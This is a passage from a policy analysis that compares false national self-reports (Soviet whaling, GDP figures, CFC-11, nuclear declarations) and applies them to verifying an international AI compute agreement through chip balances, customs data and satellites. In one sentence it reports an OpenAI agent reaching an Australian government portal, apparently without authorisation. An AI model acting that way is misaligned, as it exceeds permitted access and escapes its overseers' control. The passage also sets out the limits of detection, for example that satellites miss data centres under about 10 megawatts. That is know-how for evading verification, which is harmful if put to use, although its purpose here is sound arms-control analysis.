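Soviet whaling is an unusual case of false reporting because researchers later obtained both the false figures and the true ones. Members of the International Whaling Commission reported their catches each year, and the commission's scientists used the reports to estimate how many whales were left. Soviet factory ships kept accurate records for their government and sent false ones to the commission.

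The Soviet Union reported killing 2,710 humpback whales in the southern hemisphere in the decades after the Second World War, but the real number was more than 48,000. Across all species and oceans, it left about 180,000 whales out of its reports. It also overstated its catch of some species it was allowed to hunt, which helped explain the amount of oil and meat its ships brought home.

Money from whale products explains only part of this. Soviet planners set production targets and rewarded crews for exceeding them, so ships killed whatever they met. The people who compiled the reports worked for the ministry that set the targets, and until 1972 the inspectors on each factory ship came from the ship's own country. After members agreed to exchange observers, the worst illegal catches stopped, although some false reporting continued.

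Warning signs had appeared around 1960, when the whaling stations on the coasts of Australia and New Zealand suddenly ran short of humpbacks. The reported catches could not explain the shortage, but a falling population has several possible causes, and scientists had no independent count of the kills. The Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov made the truth public in 1993, some 45 years after the deception began. Several of his colleagues had kept copies of the real records, at some risk to themselves.

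### Economic growth and night lights

When a government falsifies its growth figures, researchers usually cannot find accurate records to compare them with. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martínez 2022) instead compared the reported growth of 184 countries between 1992 and 2013 with satellite measurements of their lights at night. Lights are a rough guide to economic activity, but finance ministries do not control the satellite data.

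Martínez found that the same increase in night-time light went with more reported economic growth in autocracies than in democracies. If every government reported honestly, the reported growth should be about the same. He estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so an autocracy whose economy grew by 3 per cent would report about 4 per cent.

The gap remained when Martínez tested many differences that might change how much light growth produces in autocracies, such as having more heavy industry or fewer street lamps. The overstatement also fits governments' incentives. Some poor countries lose access to cheap World Bank loans if their income appears too high, and he found no overstatement among autocracies until they had stopped qualifying for those loans.

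His estimate is an average, so it does not show whether any particular government misreported. It is still useful evidence about self-reporting because it covers nearly every country, not just a few governments caught lying. The average error is small compared with that in the Soviet whaling figures. Many others watch an economy, including banks and trading partners, so a government that claimed 15 per cent growth during a recession would convince nobody.

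### Gases in the air

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone, and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required all countries to stop producing it by 2010. Countries reported production close to zero.

Monitoring stations around the world measure how much CFC-11 is in the air. Because the gas breaks down slowly and at a known rate, scientists can work out how much is being emitted. *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) reported that emissions after 2012 were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than before, an increase of some 25 per cent. Old foam and scrapped refrigerators could not easily account for the rise, so somebody was probably making the gas again.

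*Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced part of the global increase to eastern China. The study used measurements from one station in South Korea and one in Japan, along with wind models, to calculate where the polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly in Shandong and Hebei provinces, accounting for between 40 and 60 per cent of the global increase. The rest may have come from other parts of China or from other countries, but too few stations were near enough to tell.

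China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level. The false figure had lasted about six years. The government may not have known it was false, because illegal workshops do not report their production. A state can therefore submit a false figure in good faith when the private data behind it are dishonest or missing.

Another gas, HFC-23, is a by-product of making refrigerants and a powerful greenhouse gas. China and India announced programmes to destroy it. In *Increase in Global Emissions of HFC-23 Despite Near-Total Expected Reductions*, Stanley and colleagues (2020) calculated that these programmes should have cut world emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. But measurements showed that emissions in 2018 were the highest on record, at 15,900 tonnes.

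Reports can also be wrong without anyone hiding anything. *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain* (Alvarez et al., 2018) used ground and aircraft measurements to estimate that the industry emitted 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, about 60 per cent more than the American government's official estimate. The government had multiplied the number of wells, valves and other equipment by standard leakage rates, which missed much of what escapes when equipment fails. Because it had published this method, outsiders could see where the error was likely to be.

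*Reconciling Global-Model Estimates and Country Reporting of Anthropogenic Forest CO2 Sinks* (Grassi and colleagues, 2018) examined a gap of about 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year between what countries reported for land and forests and what global models estimated. The gap was mostly due to definitions. Countries use a broader definition of managed forest than the one used in the models, so they claim more of the carbon that forests absorb. A verification body should check that it and the state are using the same definitions before accusing the state of misreporting.

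### When reports were accurate

| Report | Who compiled it | Outside evidence at the time | How long the error lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | The government running the secret programme | Inspections of declared sites only | About ten years |
| North Korea, plutonium | The government running the secret programme | Samples and satellite images | Months to detect, never corrected |
| South Africa, uranium | A government that had given up its weapons | Plant records, samples and wide access | No significant error found |
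| Syria, chemical | The government running the secret programme | Samples and investigations of attacks | Nearly 13 years, although doubts began within one |
| Soviet Union, whales | The ministry that set the catch targets | None on the ships until 1972 | About 45 years |
| China, CFC-11 | A ministry that depended on factories' data | Air monitoring | About six years |
| United States, methane | An environment agency using standard leakage rates | Measurements from the ground and from aircraft | Several years |

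The accuracy of a state's report depended less on the stakes than on whether the government still wanted what it was supposed to declare. Iraq, North Korea and Syria did, and their reports were false. South Africa's declaration concerned enough uranium for several bombs, yet it proved accurate. False reports are therefore hard for a verification body to predict, because it can observe the stakes but has to guess at the government's intentions.

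How long an error lasted depended mostly on whether outsiders could take their own measurements. Nobody could count the whales independently, so the deception lasted for decades. CFC-11 mixes into air that anyone can sample, so a few laboratories exposed the problem without asking a government for access. Outside measurements were also more useful when they measured the same quantity that states reported. Night lights are only loosely related to output, so they can reveal an average bias but not a particular false figure.

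Even after an error is found, correcting it seems to require either a government willing to cooperate or access that the government cannot refuse. Inspectors had good evidence early on that North Korea's and Syria's declarations were incomplete, but they could not complete either one. China's government could enforce its own law against the producers once others had shown it the problem, and it had no strong reason to protect them.

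Who compiles the data also matters. In the whaling case, the same ministry set the targets and wrote the reports, and the inspectors on board answered to the same state.

The American methane estimate was more than a third below the measured level, even though the agency that produced it had no obvious motive to understate emissions. Independence removes a motive for lying, but an independent body can still report inaccurate figures if its method is poor.

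These comparisons rest on very few cases, and the conditions overlap. South Africa had good records, gave wide access and had changed its policy, so nobody can say which of the three did most to make its declaration reliable.

### The cases nobody has found

The record also gives a distorted picture of how often states lie. Exposed lies lead to inquiries, books and research grants, while accurate reports seldom attract attention. Successful lies are missing from the record as lies because everyone takes them for accurate reports.

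Suppose 100 states each submit a declaration, and 20 of the declarations are false. Outsiders expose ten of the false ones, and researchers study those ten along with four of the 80 accurate ones. In that research, ten of the 14 declarations, or 71 per cent, would be false, although the true rate is 20 per cent. Someone who looked only at official findings would underestimate the rate, counting ten false declarations out of 100.

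Studies that cover every reporter avoid part of this problem. Martínez did not select countries for having been caught cheating, and air-monitoring stations measure the world's total emissions regardless of what countries report. Nuclear safeguards also offer a partial check. In recent years, after inspections and with the wider access that the Additional Protocol gives, the IAEA has concluded that all nuclear material in around 70 states remained in peaceful use. Most of those states probably told the truth, since they had little reason to want a bomb. Their record is therefore a poor guide to what a state would declare if it badly wanted what the agreement forbade.

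Lies take time to expose, which also makes self-reports look more accurate than they are. A study of self-reporting in 1985 would have counted Iraq's nuclear declarations and the Soviet whaling records as accurate. Some declarations that look sound in 2026 may also be false, most likely those that can't yet be checked against outside measurements.

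## When the most capable members supply most of the data

Nobody can sample the work of a data centre the way laboratories sampled the air for CFC-11, so an AI verification body would get much of its information from governments. The United States and China matter far more than the rest because they hold most of the world's AI compute, and their intelligence services are among the most likely to find a site that another state has hidden. Together they also owe about 44 per cent of the IAEA's regular budget.

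### Where the compute is

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles records of about 500 AI supercomputers. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of their total performance and China 15 per cent, the same shares as states A and B in the invented example. Britain, Germany and Japan, once leading supercomputing powers, had marginal shares. The dataset covers only 10–20 per cent of the world's capacity because it relies on what owners make public, and Google publishes little about where it uses its own chips. Pilz and colleagues still believe the overall distribution is broadly representative.

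Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, used customs records to estimate where chips have gone. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, so the gap is still growing.

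The ratio between the two countries depends on the measure. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful, so an inventory that only counted chips would nearly double its share. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts US computing power at 16 times China's, while Epoch AI's shares imply about seven times. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) uses 16 for training compute alone, which may explain the difference. Chinese figures are also less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats them as lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers have verified, and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

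Few companies train the strongest models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI were using in December 2025. Its median estimates add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so if the two figures describe roughly the same date, these five American developers were using more than a third of it. The leading Chinese developers include Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, attributes nearly all the compute used to train frontier models to the United States and China.

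### What the body would need from them

If a large member stops paying, other members or a reserve can replace the money, at least for a while, but nobody can replace the data it provides about its own sites. That data also goes out of date quickly. The Stanford report says that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a complete inventory from a year ago would cover only about 30 per cent of today's compute.

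A verification body depends less heavily on these members for expertise. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and many of them have worked abroad, so general knowledge of AI is more widely spread than compute. Few organisations have carried out very large training runs, so experience of them is much rarer. An inspector who knows how an operator might disguise such a run has probably worked for one of the companies under inspection.

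The body would also need intelligence about other members, especially about sites missing from their declarations. A state that supplies this intelligence gains a different kind of influence from one that withholds its own data. The supplier can direct inspectors towards its rivals and stay silent about its friends, and its own sites may never be reported.

### The argument that such a body cannot be independent

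The pessimistic argument is that a verification body will avoid findings that might make the members with most of the compute stop cooperating. The body needs data from those members, who can withhold it, and nobody else can supply it.

Curl expects an AI organisation to make decisions that upset its members, because anything that seems to shift the balance of power towards the United States or China will anger the other. Compulsory dues can make the organisation's income less dependent on its members' goodwill, but data about a member's own computers will always depend partly on that member.

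The body clearly needs the data. Scher and Thiergart are optimistic about verification, but they still say it requires some participation from the monitored countries. Suppose A has 150 of the hypothetical body's 200 declared sites, B has 30 and the others have 20 in total. Without A's declaration, inspectors could check the other 50 sites perfectly and still not know whether the agreement was working.

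The body may need less data than governments fear. To verify a limit on training runs, inspectors need to know that no run exceeded it, but not what a company's models can do or how it designs them. An agreement that requires less data also leaves states less to use as leverage.

### Refusing openly and leaving things out

A state can withhold its data, but it would have no innocent explanation for an empty declaration, whereas it can blame a late payment on its legislature. If A sent nothing, B would have a reason to stop complying too. A would probably do better to declare most of its sites and withhold the ones it cared about.

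Something similar already happens in nuclear safeguards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear-weapon states and does not oblige them to accept inspections. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear sites to the IAEA, except those with direct significance for national security. He was responding to industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan, which feared that inspections would put their companies at a disadvantage. The other four later reached similar agreements with the agency. Each government decides which civilian facilities to offer, the agency selects a few to inspect, and the government can withdraw material or take a facility off the list.

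The IAEA's yearly conclusion about these five states covers only the material at the selected facilities. The conclusion is that this material stayed in peaceful use or that the state withdrew it as the agreement allows. The inspectors report accurately, but the rules favour these states by letting each government choose the small area that the inspectors report on.

The treaty's justification, that these five states are allowed to have nuclear weapons anyway, would not apply to an AI agreement that limited A's development. A would probably still ask to exclude its military data centres. If A opened 120 of its 150 sites, the body could publish an honest conclusion about those 120 and list the other 30 as unexamined. Other governments could then decide how far to rely on the conclusion. The body's right to publish that list may matter more to its independence than any rule about its budget.

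### Who else could supply the information

The pessimistic argument is weakest in its claim that nobody can replace the members' data, which is mostly wrong for the total number of chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, and 何 notes that Epoch AI could follow chips through customs records because Taiwan packages nearly all the advanced ones. Much of the evidence about American and Chinese compute is therefore outside both countries.

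Using data from Taiwan would be awkward because Taiwan is not a UN member and Beijing would object to any arrangement that treated it as a state. The IAEA has worked around a similar problem and inspects nuclear sites in Taiwan, although Taiwan is not an IAEA member. China might still reject Taiwanese figures showing that China had more chips than it had declared.

Outside estimates can also depend on the companies they are supposed to check. Epoch AI estimates who owns Nvidia's chips by combining Nvidia's disclosures with analysts' estimates and companies' capital spending figures. Nvidia's disclosures are more trustworthy than a voluntary report because investors and regulators can punish a listed company that lies about its sales. But if Nvidia made an honest mistake, it would probably carry over into Epoch AI's estimate.

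Outsiders find it much harder to establish what the chips compute. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for Google DeepMind's compute runs from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, mainly because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other uses. The range is this wide even though DeepMind's parent is a listed company in an unusually open country. A forbidden run on 10,000 chips would be less than 1 per cent of the range's width, so the body would need the operator's records or instruments inside the data centre to detect it.

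The gaps are different in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) names the large American cloud companies but refers to the owners in China only as "Chinese customers". But most Chinese developers publish their best models, so anyone can download and test them. Heffernan, writing for a trading website, reports that a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities. China did not have to share any secret data for that test. The best American models are mostly closed, so testers need the developer's permission.

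The body would therefore lose different abilities depending on which country stopped cooperating. Without the United States, it could still estimate the number of chips fairly well but would struggle to examine the strongest models. Without China, it could test many models but would know less about where the chips were. Krawec examined 24 IAEA tools for use on AI, and a body with even half as many would not have to rely on one kind of evidence. Whichever country withdrew, though, the body would lose most of its ability to find a hidden training run at a known site there.

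### Whether findings favour the supplier

The World Health Organization's handling of the coronavirus in January 2020 is a warning about depending on a member for information. Curl mentions observers who thought WHO was slow to declare an emergency because it feared losing China's voluntary contributions. WHO's need for information from China explains the episode at least as well. In June 2020 the Associated Press reported on recordings of internal WHO meetings in which officials complained that China was sharing too little, while WHO publicly praised China's openness. Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before the government released it. WHO seems to have used praise to keep information coming, which is close to what the pessimistic argument predicts, although WHO had no power to inspect.

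The inspections in Iraq show what can happen when one member supplies the intelligence. From 1991, the UN Special Commission looked for Iraq's missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. It used American U-2 spy planes and satellite images, and governments lent it many of its staff. This help was valuable because Iraq was hiding a great deal and the UN had no spies. Later in the decade, the commission also listened to Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq was concealing things. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used this operation to collect intelligence for its own purposes. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made that accusation much easier to believe.

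In December 1999, the Security Council replaced the commission with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees and whose money came from Iraq's oil sales. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence services but gave them no information in return. After inspections began in late 2002, inspectors visited many sites that those services had suggested. Blix said afterwards that they had found something at only three of these sites, and that none of it involved weapons of mass destruction.

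In the same months, the IAEA checked documents from Washington that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. On 7 March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic and that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States was the agency's largest funder and one of its main sources of intelligence, and it was about to go to war. It later opposed a third term for ElBaradei but gave up, and he was reappointed in 2005. The inspectors could reach an independent finding because they could examine the documents and visit Iraq themselves, but they could not make Washington act on it.

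These cases suggest that a body is most at risk of favouring its suppliers when it cannot check the data they provide. In January 2020, WHO had no way to get Chinese data without China's cooperation, and it was deferential. The IAEA could test the Niger documents and contradicted the government that had supplied them, so the cases don't support the claim that a body must favour its suppliers.

### Intelligence that inspectors cannot show

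States often keep intelligence to themselves even when they want a violation exposed, because publishing it could reveal a spy or a method of interception. Carnegie and Carson (2019) call this the disclosure dilemma and argue that an international organisation can ease it by promising to protect what it receives. Using data on intelligence given to the IAEA and on nuclear programmes worldwide, they found that stronger protection led states to share more and was followed by fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

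The IAEA improved its protection of secrets after the Iraqi discoveries of 1991, but it also gained wider inspection powers in that period, so it is hard to say how much of the agency's later improvement came from secrecy alone. The mechanism is still plausible, and Carnegie and Carson describe a similar one for companies' secrets in trade disputes in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). An AI body would receive secrets from both governments and companies.

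They also warn that this solution gives well-informed states a subtle form of influence. In Iran's case, for example, the IAEA received documents from 2005 onward about suspected work on nuclear weapons, but the states that supplied them did not allow it to give Iran copies of much of the material. Iran called the documents forgeries and complained that it could not answer evidence it was not allowed to have. By November 2011 the agency could say that more than ten member states had given it information, and that this information was consistent with its own findings. The number of sources made the case much stronger than one government's file would have been.

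The invented body could adopt a similar standard. It could use secret intelligence from one member to decide where to look, but publish a finding only if its inspectors, or members with no close ties to the accuser, had supporting evidence. B could then prompt an inspection of one of A's buildings, but a document that nobody else had seen would not be enough for a finding against A.

### What governments learn only from companies

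Even an honest government may not know whether its declaration is accurate, because companies own much of the compute it has to declare. In the dataset that Pilz and colleagues compiled, companies' share of total performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. By Epoch AI's estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. They averaged about 14 per cent each, roughly as much as China, so an error in one company's inventory could matter as much as an error in a large country's declaration.

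A government may also have to ask two companies about the same chip. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from cloud companies. The cloud company knows where the chips are, and the developer knows what they are computing. Inspectors can compare the cloud company's bills with the developer's register. The two should match, because the cloud company wants payment for every hour and the developer doesn't want to pay for hours it never used.

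The check is weaker when one corporate group owns the chips and trains the models, as Google and Meta do. By Epoch AI's median estimates, those two groups and SpaceXAI accounted for 52 per cent of the compute that the five leading developers used. For these companies, inspectors would have to compare the registers with electricity use or with measurements from their own instruments.

The ownership of a data centre can be unclear too. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined Megaspeed International, which news organisations have described as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia. C4ADS found a web of owners that may have ties to China. If a government doesn't know who owns a company on its territory, it can't say which state controls the chips.

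China's government would also have trouble declaring smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, and its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. The owners have good reason to hide these chips, and if the government found and declared them anyway, it would help the United States close the smuggling routes. China's declaration might be more complete if inspectors recorded the chips without asking how they had arrived, but the United States would be reluctant to accept that.

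Companies also control what governments hear about incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, reached an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the event and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out. If Australia had filed a report on AI incidents in July, it would have omitted this one in good faith, unless officials had noticed it themselves. An American report filed then would also have omitted it, because OpenAI did not yet know.

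The same applies to the pace of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring that pace, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. It noted that its own models had made the ratings. That same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", also by its own measurements. Both companies may be right, and Anthropic at least disclosed the weakness in its method. But if an agreement set extra duties for companies that had automated a certain share of their research, each company would decide when its own duties began.

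Unlike an international body, a government can require companies to report and punish them for lying. But the government may be less willing to use that power when an honest report would embarrass its leading company abroad. The verification body should therefore ask for companies' original records along with the government's summary. Whistleblowers can also provide information without going through the company or the government. Baker and colleagues consider how to protect whistleblowers from suppression by their own state, but warn that a whistleblower programme's success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

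### Two rivals checking each other

Concentration also has an advantage. Scher and Thiergart point out that when fewer countries have the compute, fewer governments need to take part in verification. If the two countries with the most compute have opposite interests, each also has a reason to expose the other's violations. B may lack A's computing power, but it has intelligence services and experts, and it would suffer if A secretly broke the limit.

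Monitoring by a rival state worked in the Cold War, although slowly. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. Members of the US Congress visited the site in 1987, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty. No international inspectorate took part, and the Soviet Union had not declared the violation.

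Rivals can also build tools that work without either side having to trust the other. Baker and colleagues describe devices that both sides vet before attaching them to AI chips, and small computing centres that both sides can physically secure. If engineers can make these work, B would not have to trust A's register, and the international staff could use the same readings.

Suppose other members think there is a 20 per cent chance that A has a hidden data centre. If it does, B has a 40 per cent chance of finding it and an 80 per cent chance of telling the body about what it finds, so the overall chance that B reports the site is 32 per cent. If A has no such site, there is a 10 per cent chance that B accuses it anyway, by mistake or to cause trouble. Inspectors may also be able to check accusations with a method that supports 80 per cent of true ones and 5 per cent of false ones.

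| What the members learn | Chance that A has a hidden data centre |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| B makes no accusation | 16% |
| B accuses A, and nobody can check | 44% |
| B accuses A, and the check supports it | 93% |
| B accuses A, and the check does not support it | 14% |

In this illustration, the value of B's intelligence depends heavily on the check. An accusation alone more than doubles the probability that A is guilty, but A is still more likely to be innocent. If inspectors support the accusation, the case becomes strong. The others learn very little from B's silence, because B misses or holds back most of what it could report.

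Better protection for secrets would also help. If B shared only half of what it found, the body would learn of a hidden site 20 per cent of the time instead of 32 per cent.

### When rivalry does not help

Two rivals may both want to keep the same information secret. During the Korean War, the American government knew that Soviet pilots were flying combat missions against its aircraft but kept this from the public. Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that both sides hid the fighting because publicity would have made it harder to keep the war limited.

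The United States and China could be in the same position over AI. Both might want to keep military data centres out of an agreement, and each would then have a reason not to ask about the other's. Either government could also keep a discovery about the other to itself and use it later in talks about tariffs or chip exports. The two states would still monitor each other, but the other members would learn nothing from it.

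Accusations that nobody can check cause the opposite problem. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Laos and Cambodia, where people had described a "yellow rain". UN investigators could not confirm this. Matthew Meselson and other scientists concluded that the yellow spots were bee droppings. The United States had also accused the Soviet Union of causing the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which Meselson later mapped, and that accusation was correct. Without access to the sites, other governments had no good way to tell which accusation to believe.

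AI already has a dispute of this kind. Heffernan reports accusations that Moonshot trained its models partly on restricted American chips in countries such as Thailand and extracted knowledge from American models' answers. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. An inspector with access to the data centres could settle much of the question about the chips. Without an inspector, governments will tend to believe the side they already trust.

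Rivalry is also less useful when one side can see much more than the other. If member A can find member B's hidden sites but B can't find A's, most accusations will be against B, even if both cheat equally often. The body's record would then make A look more honest than B. Baker and colleagues note that national intelligence is harder for third parties to verify than other kinds of evidence, so smaller members could not easily correct the bias.

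### What smaller members can contribute

Smaller members could provide some of the missing checks. Thailand could let inspectors into a data centre on its territory without permission from Washington or Beijing, although both might press it to refuse. Trade records can also help. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz suspected a smuggling route that neither government had reported, because Chinese and Malaysian customs figures didn't match. Japan and the Netherlands know which factories have bought their chipmaking equipment.

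Some of the other members also have expertise, as Britain showed when it helped assess Kimi K3. Several national testing institutes could test the same model separately and compare their results before the body reported a finding. A joint test by close allies is less convincing to China than one that also includes, for example, Brazil or Singapore.

Smaller members would need their own analysts to make use of all this. Under the scheme that gives the United States and China unfiltered access to everything the technical body receives, the others could only accept or reject what those two told them. The invented body could reserve 20 analysts' posts for people from countries other than A and B, and give them the same access to the files. The posts would cost €5 million a year at €250,000 each, about 4 per cent of the budget. Some of these analysts would still feel pressure from home, since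 many smaller countries depend on A or B for chips, trade or defence. Choosing analysts from countries that depend on different powers would at least make it harder for one government to influence them all.

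## Checking AI declarations against other evidence

A government that declares its AI chips states how many it has, where they are and what they have computed. Evidence about each claim also exists outside the government's own files, because a factory shipped the chips, a utility supplies electricity to the building that houses them, and engineers know what ran there. The table lists the main kinds of evidence and gives the cost of several at the invented body's rates.

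| Evidence | What it measures | Who controls it | Likely cost | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who first bought them | Chip makers | Under €8 million a year to inspect every advanced factory once | Partly; outsiders have only estimates |
| Customs data | Chips and servers crossing a border | Customs authorities | A few analysts | Yes, where governments share it |
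| Satellite images | Large data centres | Anyone who buys or takes the images | Images and a few analysts | Yes, above about 10 megawatts |
| Power use | Roughly how much hardware is running | Utilities and operators | Low if utilities cooperate | Yes, as a rough check |
| Site inspections | The number and identity of chips at a site | The body, with the host's consent | About €0.4 million per extra inspection | Yes |
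| Location signals | Whether an installed chip is near its declared site | Whoever runs the servers that contact it | $2.5–12.5 million a year | As a prototype |
| Monitoring devices | What the chips are computing | Ideally both sides together | No reliable estimate | Mostly not |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything staff know, including undeclared sites | The staff themselves | Low | Yes, but unpredictably |

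### The chip balance

To check a declared total, the body can draw up a chip balance, which compares the number of chips a state should hold with the number it declares. For one year, the calculation is:

expected stock = opening stock + chips made + imports − exports − chips scrapped

Suppose the records imply 1,000,000 chips, with a standard error (the typical size of a mistake in such an estimate) of 20,000. If the state declares 940,000, the gap is 60,000, or three standard errors. Assuming mistakes follow a bell curve, errors in the records would produce a shortfall that large only about once in 740 cases, so the body would have good reason to investigate.

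If the state declares 970,000 chips, the gap is 1.5 standard errors. Error alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one case in 15, or for about three members every year in a body with 50 honest members. But 30,000 chips are enough for three of the 10,000-chip training runs in the earlier example. An observer who had thought there was a 20 per cent chance that this state was hiding 30,000 chips should now raise that to a little under half.

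That would justify questions but not an accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest that when findings are ambiguous, the body could first ask for clarification, open a focused investigation or demand more intrusive checks in a narrow area, and only later call for a temporary shutdown of some chips or partial penalties.

The body also has to decide in advance how large a gap should lead to an investigation. If it investigates every gap above 33,000 chips, it will investigate an honest state about once in 20 years. It will catch a state that hides 60,000 chips 91 per cent of the time, but one that hides 30,000 only 44 per cent of the time. To catch a state hiding 30,000 chips 95 per cent of the time without more false alarms, it would need to cut the standard error to about 9,000 chips. To do the same for 10,000 hidden chips, it would need a standard error of about 3,000, or 0.3 per cent of the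 stock.

### How nuclear accounting compares

The IAEA has done this kind of calculation for decades. Krawec describes how the agency uses the operator's itemised list of nuclear material in a material balance evaluation, which compares what a state has declared with what inspectors have measured. The difference between the expected and measured amounts is called material unaccounted for. It is rarely zero, because some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error.

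The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the standard error the agency expects in material balances at different types of plant. The figure is 0.3 per cent for a factory making uranium fuel, which is the accuracy a chip balance would need to reveal 10,000 missing chips in a million. It is 1 per cent for a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. If such a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, the standard error is 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. At large plants, the agency therefore supplements the yearly balance with more frequent ones and uses cameras and seals to monitor the material between them.

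Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium solution. Each has a serial number, and inspectors can count chips the way they count fuel assemblies at a reactor. Most of the uncertainty comes from the records of chips made, traded and scrapped. The IAEA can match the sending state's report of a nuclear material shipment with the receiving state's, but no international body does this for chips.

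Chip stocks also grow much faster than most nuclear stocks. If a state's stock of one million chips grew 3.3-fold in a year, the same rate as the world's AI compute, a 2 per cent error would rise from 20,000 chips to 66,000. The records would have to become more accurate each year for inspectors to detect the same number of missing chips.

### Makers' records and customs data

Production is the best place to start counting chips because few companies are involved. Scher and Thiergart write that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only one makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at the chip factories could count new chips before they are sold. This would do little to account for the millions of chips already in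 use, which nobody has tracked centrally.

Chip makers know how many chips they have shipped, but most do not publish exact figures. Epoch AI therefore estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales from their revenue, often with significant uncertainty. A small error in the assumed price can change the estimate by tens of thousands of chips. Sales of €25 billion imply 1,000,000 chips at an average price of €25,000, but only about 960,000 at €26,000. The body would need the makers' shipping records to run a useful chip balance.

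Those records become less informative after the first sale. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, write that Nvidia's chips reach customers directly, through server builders, or through a few large distributors and many small resellers worldwide. They consider it infeasible to track every chip through these channels. They rate the effectiveness of checking export documents as low, though they consider the checks useful against less sophisticated offenders.

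Customs records cover some of the later movements. American exporters must file details of each shipment electronically, and the filings are available to the Census Bureau, Customs and Border Protection, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. The government does not publish the filings, and because they record cumulative shipments, they cannot show how many chips are at a site now. American rules require regular inventory reports only from certain approved data centres abroad, twice a year.

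### Satellite images and electricity

Analysts can use satellite images to look for large undeclared data centres without the host's permission. They look mainly for cooling equipment, since the buildings resemble warehouses. A site with 10,000 H100 chips gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and normally needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are rare on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones, whose equipment looks more like that of a hotel or a supermarket.

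The 10-megawatt figure is based on that one test. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and a government may be able to hide larger ones. Images also can't show what a data centre is computing.

How much satellites help therefore depends on the limit the agreement sets. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four give figures, with limits on a single training run ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a site with 10,000 of them reaches the lower limit in three days and the higher one in about eight years. Any site that could break the higher limit quickly is therefore large enough for satellites to see. The strictest of the proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would monitor groups of as few as 16 H100s, which no satellite could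 find.

With open sources, it is currently much easier to find out who owns an AI chip than where it is. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had used such sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips (probably measured in H100-equivalents) to the companies that owned them, but had identified the sites of only about 15 per cent. It had looked only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more.

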